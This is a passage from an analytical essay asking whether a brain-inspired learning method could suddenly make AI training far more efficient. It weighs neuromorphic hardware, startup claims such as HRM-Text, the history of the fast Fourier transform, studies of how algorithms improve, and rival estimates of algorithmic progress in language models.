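In the team's second, more demanding comparison, training the spiking system to recognise handwriting took a hundredth of the energy that a deep learning network used on a GPU. But GPUs are built for far larger jobs and may waste much of their power on one this small. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, roughly 500 million times as many as the BrainScaleS-2 chip, which its developers have no plans to scale up.

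Intel's Loihi 2 chip reduced both computation and energy use. Mike Davies, director of Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, and his colleagues adapted ordinary deep learning algorithms for audio and video to run on it. A standard network processes every frame of a video from scratch, while the adapted one stores information from earlier frames and does new calculations only where the picture changes. On one video task, Loihi 2 used 1/150th of the energy of a GPU running the standard version. Part of this saving comes from skipping calculations and part from the hardware, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. A language model would probably benefit less, because it receives a new token at every step and has fewer unchanged inputs to skip.

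Intel has also joined 1,152 of these chips into a machine called Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, about as many as an owl's brain. Matching the human brain's 100 billion neurons would take nearly 90 such machines, and researchers would still need to work out what to run on them. James Aimone, a neuroscientist at Sandia National Laboratories, thinks the hardware may be best suited to algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

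Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, has pointed out that the algorithms behind deep learning date from the 1980s but succeeded only in the early 2010s, when researchers began running them on GPUs. A brain-like method could likewise already exist but look unpromising because it suits no widely used chip. The third premise would then be false as stated.

### Companies looking for a more efficient learner

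Liquid AI, which MIT researchers founded around 2023, based its first networks on *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Equations that imitate the worm's nerve cells let these "liquid" networks keep adjusting after training. In a test published in 2023, the researchers trained several networks to fly a drone towards objects in a wood, then moved one object, a red chair, to new surroundings. A liquid network with 34 neurons and about 12,000 weights outperformed the largest conventional network in the test, which had about 250,000 weights.

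The advantage looks smaller in larger models. In January 2025 the company announced a language model with 7 billion weights and claimed it outperformed typical models of the same size. That could be useful, but it is a much smaller gain than the twentyfold saving in weights on the drone task. Kanaka Rajan, a neuroscientist at Harvard, also warns that the constant adjustment takes a lot of computation.

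Numenta, a California company, works more directly on the question that interests Byrnes. Its co-founder Jeff Hawkins believes that small columns of cells throughout the cortex each learn models of objects and ideas. The company's Thousand Brains Project, announced in 2024, aims to turn this theory into AI that learns about the world in real time. In early simulations, each artificial column could learn to recognise hundreds of complex objects. But Numenta hasn't yet shown that the approach works in practice, and most neuroscientists haven't accepted the theory.

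Sapient moved from puzzles to language in May 2026, when it announced HRM-Text, a language model with one billion weights that uses HRM's nested loops (Sapient Intelligence, 2026). The company says the model performs competitively after training on as little as a thousandth of the tokens used for leading models. This is the boldest efficiency claim any of these companies has made for a general language model, and it can be checked for the problems found in the earlier systems.

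### A test for claimed breakthroughs

Any such claim needs a well-tuned baseline. Glass and colleagues retuned TRM before comparing their own model with it, and corrected a mistake in how earlier researchers had labelled the altered mazes. TRM's best score on the mazes rose from the published 85.3 per cent to 94.5 per cent. Their own model scored 94.2 per cent, about nine points above TRM's published score but no better than its new one.

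For a fair comparison, both methods must also use the same data, including altered copies of it and any worked examples from the test. The compute count has to include repeated passes through the same weights, any training at test time, and the original training of any model that the developers converted or imitated. It should also include voting. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* reports that choosing the most common of 1,000 answers added 10.75 points to TRM's score.

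A gain measured at one scale may not hold at larger ones. Suppose a new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 2 at 10²⁰. If the trend continues, the gain will vanish by 10²² FLOP, far below a frontier budget. If the gain instead grows from 2 to 4 over that range, the same trend will bring it to 32 at 10²⁶. Developers therefore need to measure both the new method and the existing one at several scales and fit a curve to each. They also need to test on a broad set of tasks, and someone with no stake in the result should repeat the work.

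HRM's original results do poorly on this test:

| Condition | How HRM does |
|---|---|
| Well-tuned baseline | Fails. An untuned transformer came within about 5 points once it had the outer loop. |
| Equal data | Holds for the small transformer, but not for the language models in the headline comparison. |
| All compute counted | Fails. The comparison matched the number of weights, and HRM used more compute. |
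| Several scales with a fitted curve | Fails. Wang and colleagues varied the depth of the network on Sudoku but fitted no scaling law. |
| Broad tasks | Fails. The tasks were all grid puzzles, and HRM couldn't transfer from 9-by-9 to 4-by-4 Sudokus. |
| Independent replication | Passes. ARC Prize measured 32 per cent on hidden tasks. |

HRM-Text does better on breadth because it is a language model. But the number of training tokens alone is weak evidence of efficiency, since developers often train on extra text so that they can use a smaller, cheaper model. If a leading model uses 16 trillion tokens, a thousandth of that is 16 billion. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the recommended amount for any transformer with one billion weights is about 20 billion, so HRM-Text's training set may be ordinary for a model of its size. Its nested loops also increase the computation for each token.

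The relevant test of HRM-Text is how much better it performs than a plain transformer with the same data and total compute. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B* describes the training data as structured public datasets. If larger models wrote any of that text, HRM-Text also benefited from their training compute. A plain transformer trained on the same text would have the same advantage, so the comparison would still be fair.

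Sapient has released the model openly, and the experiment would be cheap. At the price quoted earlier, $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $700. For about $70,000, researchers could do 100 such runs, enough to tune both designs and compare them at several smaller scales.

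## Sudden algorithmic gains in the history of computing

The fourth premise is that the gain from a brain-like method would come in one large step. The history of algorithms outside AI gives some idea of how plausible this is. Computer scientists have occasionally replaced an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, with one that needs thousands of times fewer steps. The best-known case is the fast Fourier transform.

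### The fast Fourier transform

A Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies that make it up. For a recording with N samples, the transform has N results, one per frequency. Each result is a sum over all N samples, so calculating them all directly takes about N² steps.

The fast method splits the samples into the even-numbered and the odd-numbered ones. Transforming N/2 samples takes N²/4 steps, so the two halves together take N²/2. Each result from a half is useful for two of the final frequencies, so combining the halves takes only about N more steps. One split therefore removes nearly half the work. The same trick works on the halves, then on the quarters, and so on down to single samples. That makes log₂ N rounds of splitting with about N steps in each, or N log₂ N steps in total. For N = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576:

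direct method: N² ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² steps

fast method: N log₂ N = 1,048,576 × 20 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁷ steps

gain: N / log₂ N ≈ 52,000

The two methods give the same answer, but on a machine that performs a million steps a second, the direct method would take nearly 13 days and the fast one would take 21 seconds.

Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the essentials of the fast Fourier transform in the early nineteenth century. According to *The FFT* (2000), he wanted to interpolate the orbits of asteroids from evenly spaced observations, which meant long calculations by hand. His method appeared in print only after his death, in Latin.

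Several people rediscovered the fast Fourier transform. *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm* (Cooley, 1987) describes a 1942 paper by Danielson and Lanczos that contained the splitting trick. They reported that an analysis with 8 coefficients took 10 minutes by hand and one with 64 took 140 minutes, or 14 times as long. The direct method would have taken about 64 times as long. But they published in a journal that few specialists in numerical methods read, and they suggested repeating the split only two or three times.

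The version that caught on began in 1963, when the statistician John Tukey showed the idea to Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM. Garwin wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic records, and he asked James Cooley, a new colleague, to write a program. Cooley didn't see why it mattered and gave it low priority until Garwin's phone calls persuaded him to do it. Cooley and Tukey published the method in April 1965. An oceanographic researcher then wrote to say that he had already programmed it from the 1942 paper for his own data and hadn't thought of publishing.

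This history supports Byrnes's view that a simple and valuable idea can go unnoticed for a very long time, but Gauss's method wasn't very valuable for most of that time. With 64 samples it reduces the work only about 11-fold, and nobody calculating by hand was going to attempt a million samples. The method became important once there were electronic computers and devices that could digitise a signal several hundred thousand times a second. By Cooley's count, high-speed electronic computers had been in use for only about 12 years in 1965, and a mathematician at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out the method independently at almost the same time. So the delay was fairly short once people had a pressing need for the method. AI developers have had a pressing need for cheaper training for years, so Gauss's long wait is a poor guide to how long a better learning method could stay hidden now.

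The jump was also smaller in practice than the formula suggests. If the density of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the rate OpenAI gives, a 52,000-fold gain equals about 31 years of hardware progress. But hardly anyone was computing million-point transforms by the direct method. In the 1950s, Tukey had helped develop a way of estimating a signal's frequencies that avoided large transforms because they took so much computation. The saving was more modest compared with what people actually did, and much of the benefit came from calculations that nobody would have attempted before. The astronomer Janine Connes, for example, used the fast Fourier transform to calculate infrared spectra of the planets from records of 512,000 points.

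### How often algorithms improve in large steps

One famous case can't show how common such jumps are. To get a representative answer, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the history of 113 algorithm families. Each family consists of the algorithms that solve one problem, such as sorting a list. They took the families from 57 textbooks and followed them through more than 1,100 research papers.

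They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it slowed the growth in the number of steps, in the worst case, as the problem's size n increased. A change from n² to n log n counts, while a program that runs twice as fast at every size does not. The size of the improvement is a ratio:

improvement = steps of old algorithm at size n / steps of new algorithm at size n

One example is finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982, researchers had reduced this to n², then n log n, then n. For a list of a million numbers, the step count fell from 10¹⁸ to 10⁶, a trillionfold gain in five years. The three improvements contributed factors of a million, about 50,000 and about 20.

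Most families did nothing of the kind. Just under half showed little or no improvement. At the other extreme, 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. These were families in which, for example, the first algorithm took an exponential number of steps, which might double with every extra item, and a later one avoided this. For the rest, the result depends heavily on the size of the problem:

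| Problem size n | Median improvement per year | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

On average, an algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Progress on a single well-defined problem therefore tends to come in a few large steps separated by long gaps, whereas computer chips have improved fairly smoothly. This is some of the best historical support for the fourth premise.

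The history of algorithms is weaker evidence for a sudden gain in AI than it looks, because the first algorithm in a family was often a brute-force method that tried every possibility. Current AI training is the product of decades of improvement, so the easiest large gain may already have been made. Progress has also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit and that the easy discoveries had run out. Even a family with room to improve was unlikely to do so in any given year. The average yearly chance of moving from n³ steps to n² was 1.55 per cent, or about 14 per cent over a decade.

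The study also covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, whereas a language model's predictions are approximations.

### Programs with many parts

Large practical programs have improved more gradually, even when the total gain was enormous. One example is linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple sums. It can find the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient, for instance. Integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of ships to send, which makes the problem much harder.

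Robert Bixby, who helped create the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) that better algorithms made linear programming about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, and better machines made it another 1,600 times faster. The algorithmic gain averages about 66 per cent a year. Before these gains, people in the field had thought that the main algorithm, which dated from 1947, was unlikely to get much better.

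For integer programming, he ran 12 versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real problems using identical machines. He compared each version with the next and multiplied the average gains together, which gave a total gain of over 29,000-fold, or close to a doubling every year. The largest gain between versions, in 1998, was slightly more than tenfold, equal to about three and a half years of progress at the average rate.

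The 1998 step came from useful theory that researchers had already published over some thirty years. Hardly any of it had reached commercial software until CPLEX's developers added as much as they could in one release. AI efficiency could jump in a similar way if someone combined many neglected ideas, although the CPLEX case suggests a gain closer to tenfold than a thousandfold.

Bixby's total may be too high. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a direct comparison of the same first and last versions on 1,734 problems, which found an average speed-up of only 67.9 times. That figure is certainly too low, because the old version solved only 15 per cent of a slightly larger set within the limit of 30,000 seconds, and the comparison leaves out the extra time it would have needed for the rest. Multiplying the gains between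 neighbouring versions avoids some of this problem, but each comparison then uses a different set of problems, those that at least one of the two versions could solve, so the product isn't the speed-up on any actual set.

Koch and colleagues also compared the best solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020. Better algorithms made linear programming about 9 times faster and integer programming about 50 times faster, while hardware contributed a factor of about 20. The algorithmic gains average roughly 12 and 23 per cent a year, well below Bixby's rates for the earlier period. These figures also understate progress, because the old solvers couldn't finish many problems that now take seconds.

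Some problems sped up far more than these averages. One took over 32 hours with the old software on an old computer and 2.67 seconds with the new software on a new one, making it nearly 44,000 times faster. The old solver had examined 28,354 branches of possible solutions, and the new one needed only one. Another problem became only 33 times faster, little more than the improvement from hardware alone. A technique that greatly speeds up one kind of problem often doesn't help with others, so the average improves much less.

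Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, examined logic problems, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. She found that progress was mostly smooth from year to year, and that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware where she could separate their effects. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades from hardware and software together, and the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year. Progress was sometimes uneven. In one series of Go matches against young human players, the head start programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and in another period it stayed the same for three years.

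Grace warns that people tend to report on the areas that improve fastest, so her rates may be too high for algorithms in general. AI Impacts adds that her findings stop in 2013, before much of the recent progress in machine learning.

Progress may be this steady because new algorithms depend on better hardware. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas, but that most need too much computing power to explore on existing machines. As computers improve, researchers can try more ideas, and some work. If so, algorithms would improve at about the pace of hardware.

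The other likely reason is that Grace and Bixby measured whole programs, while Sherry and Thompson measured the solution to one problem at a time. A chess program has many parts and has to handle many kinds of position, so a breakthrough in one part improves its overall rating only a little. Training a language model likewise depends on the architecture, the rule for updating the weights, the choice of text and much else, and the model's loss is an average over every kind of text. Most discoveries would affect only some parts of training or some kinds of text. A new learning rule could be an exception, because it would change how the model learns everything.

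### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third, makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. A much faster method would therefore immediately reduce the compute needed to train AI, without any insights from neuroscience. Mathematicians have found methods that need far fewer steps in theory, but these have made little difference in practice.

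The standard method for multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N³ multiplications, because each of the N² results is a sum of N products. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices takes only seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks, and each block as a 2-by-2 matrix of smaller blocks, so the saving repeats at every level and the total falls to about N^2.81. For N = 16,384, which allows 14 levels, the number of multiplications drops by a factor of (8/7)¹⁴, or about 6.5.

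Most of that gain disappears on a real machine. Strassen's method needs extra additions, moves more data through memory and loses some precision. Chip designers have also optimized their hardware for the standard method. Programs that use Strassen's method usually stop after one or two levels of recursion, which removes 12 to 23 per cent of the multiplications.

Mathematicians have since brought the exponent down to about 2.37, mostly by 1990. Sherry and Thompson know of no working program that uses the 1990 algorithm or its successors. These methods are usually impractical because they have such large constant factors, which are fixed multipliers on the number of steps. Sherry and Thompson found that this problem wasn't common. In the algorithm families where they could count steps exactly, constant factors made almost no difference to the size of the improvement.

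In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve the best ones, had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Strassen's method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it for this case in 56 years. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, which can be split into 4-by-4 blocks seven times over, the new method would save about 13 per cent of Strassen's multiplications, before counting any extra additions. AlphaEvolve did more for AI training by finding a better way to divide up ordinary matrix multiplication on Google's chips. This made one important routine 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent.

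Fitting the calculation to the hardware has generally mattered more than reducing the number of steps. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* reports a test that multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers. A simple Python program took more than two minutes, while NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, took 40 milliseconds, which is over 3,000 times faster. Both do roughly the same two billion operations, but NumPy uses faster code and handles the data in an order that suits the computer's memory. The gain is in speed, not compute efficiency, and AI developers already have it.

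### Whether learning allows the same kind of jump

The fast Fourier transform produced such a large gain because the problem was exact, the old method repeated a lot of work, and the repetition grew with N. Learning shares some of these features.

When a problem has an exact specification, anyone can check that a faster method gives the same answer as the direct one, and can switch to it the same day. OpenAI notes that efficiency gains are easier to measure on problems like sorting because the difficulty of the task is clearer. But nobody can write down precisely what a generally intelligent system should learn from its experience. Researchers therefore have to establish a new method's value through many tests, and one that does well on Sudoku may do badly elsewhere.

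Some parts of learning are exact calculations, though, and one of them has already produced a jump in efficiency. To improve a network, a developer needs to know how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The obvious method is to change one weight at a time and rerun the network, which takes a billion runs for a network with a billion weights. Backpropagation gets the same information with about as much computation as three runs, a gain of more than 300 million times. Like the fast Fourier transform, it reuses intermediate results that the obvious method recalculates. All current training already includes this gain, so a brain-like method would have to remove some other waste.

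It is hard to tell how much computation AI training still wastes. For some problems, mathematicians have proved a lower bound on the number of steps any algorithm needs. Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least about n log n comparisons in the worst case, and known methods come close to that, so nobody expects a thousandfold improvement. Nobody has proved a useful bound for learning from ordinary text, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP might do a thousand times more work than necessary, or hardly any more. The main reason to suspect a lot of waste is still the brain's apparent efficiency.

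A gain that grows with scale is easier to imagine, because a scaling law with a larger exponent would produce one. Suppose a new method performs as well as the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, has the same floor and has twice the exponent. Its compute-equivalent gain at budget C is then

f(C) = (C / 10¹⁸)^½

The efficiency gain is 10-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 10,000-fold at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer with a frontier budget who switched methods would see a gain comparable to the one in 1965. The change from LSTMs to transformers was a milder case.

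This kind of gain would also be much easier to notice now than in 1942, when Danielson and Lanczos could not easily try their method on a million samples. At the training prices quoted earlier, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP costs less than $100, and anyone who fitted a curve to the results would notice a tenfold gain at that scale. A published method with such an advantage could still go unnoticed if it overtook the transformer only at far larger budgets, where few people can afford to test an unproven idea.

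## How AI training became more efficient between 2012 and 2026

Outside AI, solutions to single problems have tended to improve in a few large steps, while big programs with many parts have improved smoothly. In the best-known studies, AI training also improved smoothly, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 8 to 16 months. More recent work suggests that in language models, much of this decline came from one invention, the transformer, which became more valuable as developers' budgets grew.

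### Early measurements in computer vision

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute it takes to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the current wave of interest in deep learning. They trained openly available networks from later years and recorded when each one reached that accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. By 2019, the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

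| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 2.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21 | 1.9 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 | 1.2 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 | 1.8 |

The largest step was 4.3x, which equals about 2.7 years of progress at the average rate, and it came about two years after AlexNet. None of these steps resembles the jump we would expect if the argument from the brain were right.

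The total is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown also found that a smoother schedule for shrinking the weight updates often made the newer networks look 2 to 4 times more efficient. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), a later analysis of over a hundred vision models, found faster progress, equivalent to a doubling of compute every nine months.

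### Fitting a slope to language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took a statistical approach in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. The models differed in size, training data and date, so the researchers fitted a scaling law in which each year's progress acts like extra weights and extra data:

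loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is again the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, t is the time in years, and a and b measure how fast algorithms improve. In their preferred version of the model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

The study's best-known figure, a gain of 22,000x, comes from extending a rate of this kind from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and point out that they never observed a gain of even 10,000x in their data.

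The study can't show whether progress came in steps, because its formula assumes a steady exponential rate of improvement. The researchers did check whether the rate changed after certain years, and found a pronounced difference only when they split the data at 2017. They also tried versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents changed over time, as they would if new methods helped more at larger scales. Some of these fit the data nearly as well as the preferred version.

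The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since called this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

### Removing improvements one at a time

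If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to list the improvements responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do this with ablations on a small transformer of 3.6 million weights. They swapped modern components for older ones and measured how much extra compute each swap required to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
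| Normalisation before each layer | Rescales signals before a layer processes them, not after | 1.87x |
| AdamW | Adjusts the size of the update separately for each weight | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the positions of tokens | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU | Changes the formula for a unit's output | 1.17x |
| Cosine schedule | Controls how updates shrink during training | Under 1.05x |

Even these modest gains overlap. When the researchers reverted four components together, the loss of efficiency was 1.33x, compared with the 3.55x predicted from the individual results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

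Switching from an LSTM to a modern transformer made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for changes the team couldn't easily test, including better text and better ways of splitting it into tokens, bring the total to about 76 times. Ho and colleagues' figure is about 290 times larger than that total.

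### How one invention can look like steady progress

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. They trained three families of models on the same web text: modern transformers, "retro" transformers with 2017-style components, and LSTMs. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The fitted exponents, which describe how fast models improve with compute, were 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro ones and 0.067 for LSTMs. Refinements after 2017 therefore barely changed how fast transformers improve with compute, but the original switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the rate of improvement a lot.

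The effect of that switch follows from the two scaling laws. Let C₁ be the compute an LSTM uses and C₂ the compute a retro transformer uses to reach the same loss. Above the floor, which is the same for both,

A₁ / C₁^0.067 = A₂ / C₂^0.089

Solving for C₁ gives a constant times C₂^1.33. The transformer's gain, C₁ / C₂, is therefore proportional to C₂^0.33, so it grows as developers use more compute.

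Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a gain of about 77x at the budgets of 2017. Suppose that budgets then quadruple every year, close to the historical rate of 4.1x, and that nobody invents anything else:

| Year | Budget relative to 2017 | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a 2017 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
| 2019 | 16 | 190 | 1 |
| 2021 | 256 | 480 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4,096 | 1,200 | 1 |

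Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would show efficiency rising by a steady 58 per cent a year, or about 16-fold in six years, while comparing it with the first transformer would show no progress. In their own version of this comparison, Gundlach and colleagues find gains of about 63 per cent a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary modern transformers. Developers whose compute stopped growing would therefore lose this source of progress.

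A second change, in how developers divided compute between model size and training text, also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule, now known as Kaplan scaling, that put most extra compute into larger models. The Chinchilla law of 2022 corrected this by increasing model size and training text together. With 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 41 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens, or about one token per weight. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight, the same compute would train about 9 billion weights on 180 billion tokens. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction improves efficiency by only about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 3.4x at 10²². The small gain at lower compute may be why nobody noticed the mistake sooner.

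At a typical 2023 budget for notable models, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction has three parts:

352 (LSTM to Kaplan transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The paper's unrounded total is 3,360x, or 11.7 doublings in efficiency. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of those doublings, and the transformer alone for 72 per cent. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x, but it is much closer than the combined gain from the small improvements.

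This also helps explain why Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer made training only about 7x more efficient. They modelled its advantage as nearly fixed and separate from a yearly trend, so they may have counted the part that grew with compute budgets as part of the trend.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The reconstruction depends heavily on very small models. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the largest training run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 65,000 times less than the 2023 budget to which the curves are extrapolated. A small error in the exponents therefore has a large effect on the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent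 changes remained the largest contributors across this range, so the finding that they contributed most is more secure than the estimate of the total gain.

The LSTM may also be a weak baseline at large scales. The researchers gave it a single layer because two layers did worse at every size they tested and had a shallower curve. They also tuned the LSTM's updates as carefully as the transformer's. But a developer with a budget 65,000 times larger would be unlikely to use only one layer, and a better LSTM design might have scaled more steeply. The field spent years finding good settings for large transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into LSTMs. However, the tests used passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers tend to have a larger advantage on long texts, so the experiment may understate their gains in practice.

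The fixed gain of 2x for mixture-of-experts is probably too low. In this design, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, so the model can have many weights without using them all at every step. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain keeps growing with compute. One estimates 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰. The papers disagree about the size, but even 7x would raise the total from 3,360x to nearly 12,000x, within a factor of two of Ho and colleagues' figure, and nearly all of the gain would then depend on scale.

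The contribution of better training text is harder to estimate. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect and that better data mattered far more than most of them. Gundlach and colleagues cite one study that claimed a 10x gain from its new dataset, though most of the older web datasets it compared were within 3x of one another. Filtering training data may also help less at scale. Forethought mentions a paper that found it is best not to filter at all given enough compute.

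However, better training data probably can't explain the 22,000x. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict fixed collections of text, and Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that carefully chosen training data improves those predictions only slightly. It helps much more on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which most recent estimates of progress use.

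The experiments also stop at methods from 2023 and leave out everything developers do after the main training run. Since then, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has produced models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models was about 10x in training compute, but these models cost much more to run. Forethought suspects that this gain also depends on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from rewards, but nobody has measured how the gain grows with scale.

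### Rival estimates of the recent rate

Estimates for recent years differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's main estimate from 2025 is that the training compute needed for a given level of benchmark performance falls by 6x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x across model families. Two other methods in the same study gave 20x and 10x. Ho's more recent personal guess is 10x, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to 50x.

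Comparing two models directly gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates, based on how scores on that test rise with compute, that training efficiency rose 2x to 5x a year.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. It looks at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines. The author's overall guess for the following year is 20x, with an 80 per cent range of 2x to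 200x.

Epoch AI's newsletter shows how unreliable such trend lines are. At one capability level, the compute requirement fell at a rate of 30,000x a year. In another case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Continued for a year, that rate would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times. It is more likely that xAI trained Grok 4 inefficiently than that algorithms improve this fast. Critics of MIRI's estimate also note that later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models make up for less training by using more compute when they answer.

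Catching up to an existing model is also easier than advancing the frontier. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a smaller one on its output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, a gain of more than 30x. But that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. The methods behind the best models could therefore be improving much more slowly than the 60x rate for catching up.

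Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency was improving by about 4x a year. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally about 10x. If he is right, fairly large steps do happen inside companies, but outsiders see only their combined effect.

Byrnes doubts that all these gains came from algorithms and suspects that some count the same progress twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 per cent of their rated speed, and adding more chips lowers this to 40 per cent because the chips wait longer for one another. If engineers restore the 60 per cent, that is a real 1.5x improvement, but anyone who had already counted all the new chips at 60 per cent would be counting it again. Published figures support his suspicion that such work mostly offsets the slowdown from larger clusters. According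 to a commenter on his essay, large training runs achieved between 30 and 55 per cent of their chips' rated speed from 2019 to 2025, with no strong upward trend.

Byrnes estimates that the core learning method, excluding the transformer itself, has improved by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He allows about 3x for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5x for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for newer tricks. The commenter who gave the chip figures objects that the Gundlach experiments covered only six of the field's more than 40 innovations, and that one of the others, an optimiser called Muon, gives about a 2x improvement by itself. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a large language model. His estimate is low partly because he counts better data, support for longer texts and reinforcement learning separately.

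| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | About 1.3x | Core learning method since 2018, without the transformer |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | Prediction of text, relative to LSTMs, to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3x | Prediction of text, to 2023 |
| Amodei | About 4x | Better methods in general, as of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 6x (2x to 50x) | Benchmark performance, mostly from the main training run |
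| MIRI | 16x to 60x | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 |

Byrnes's figure is the most relevant to the argument from the brain, because that argument is about a better learning method. His figure is also one of the least rigorous.

### nanochat and the cost of GPT-2

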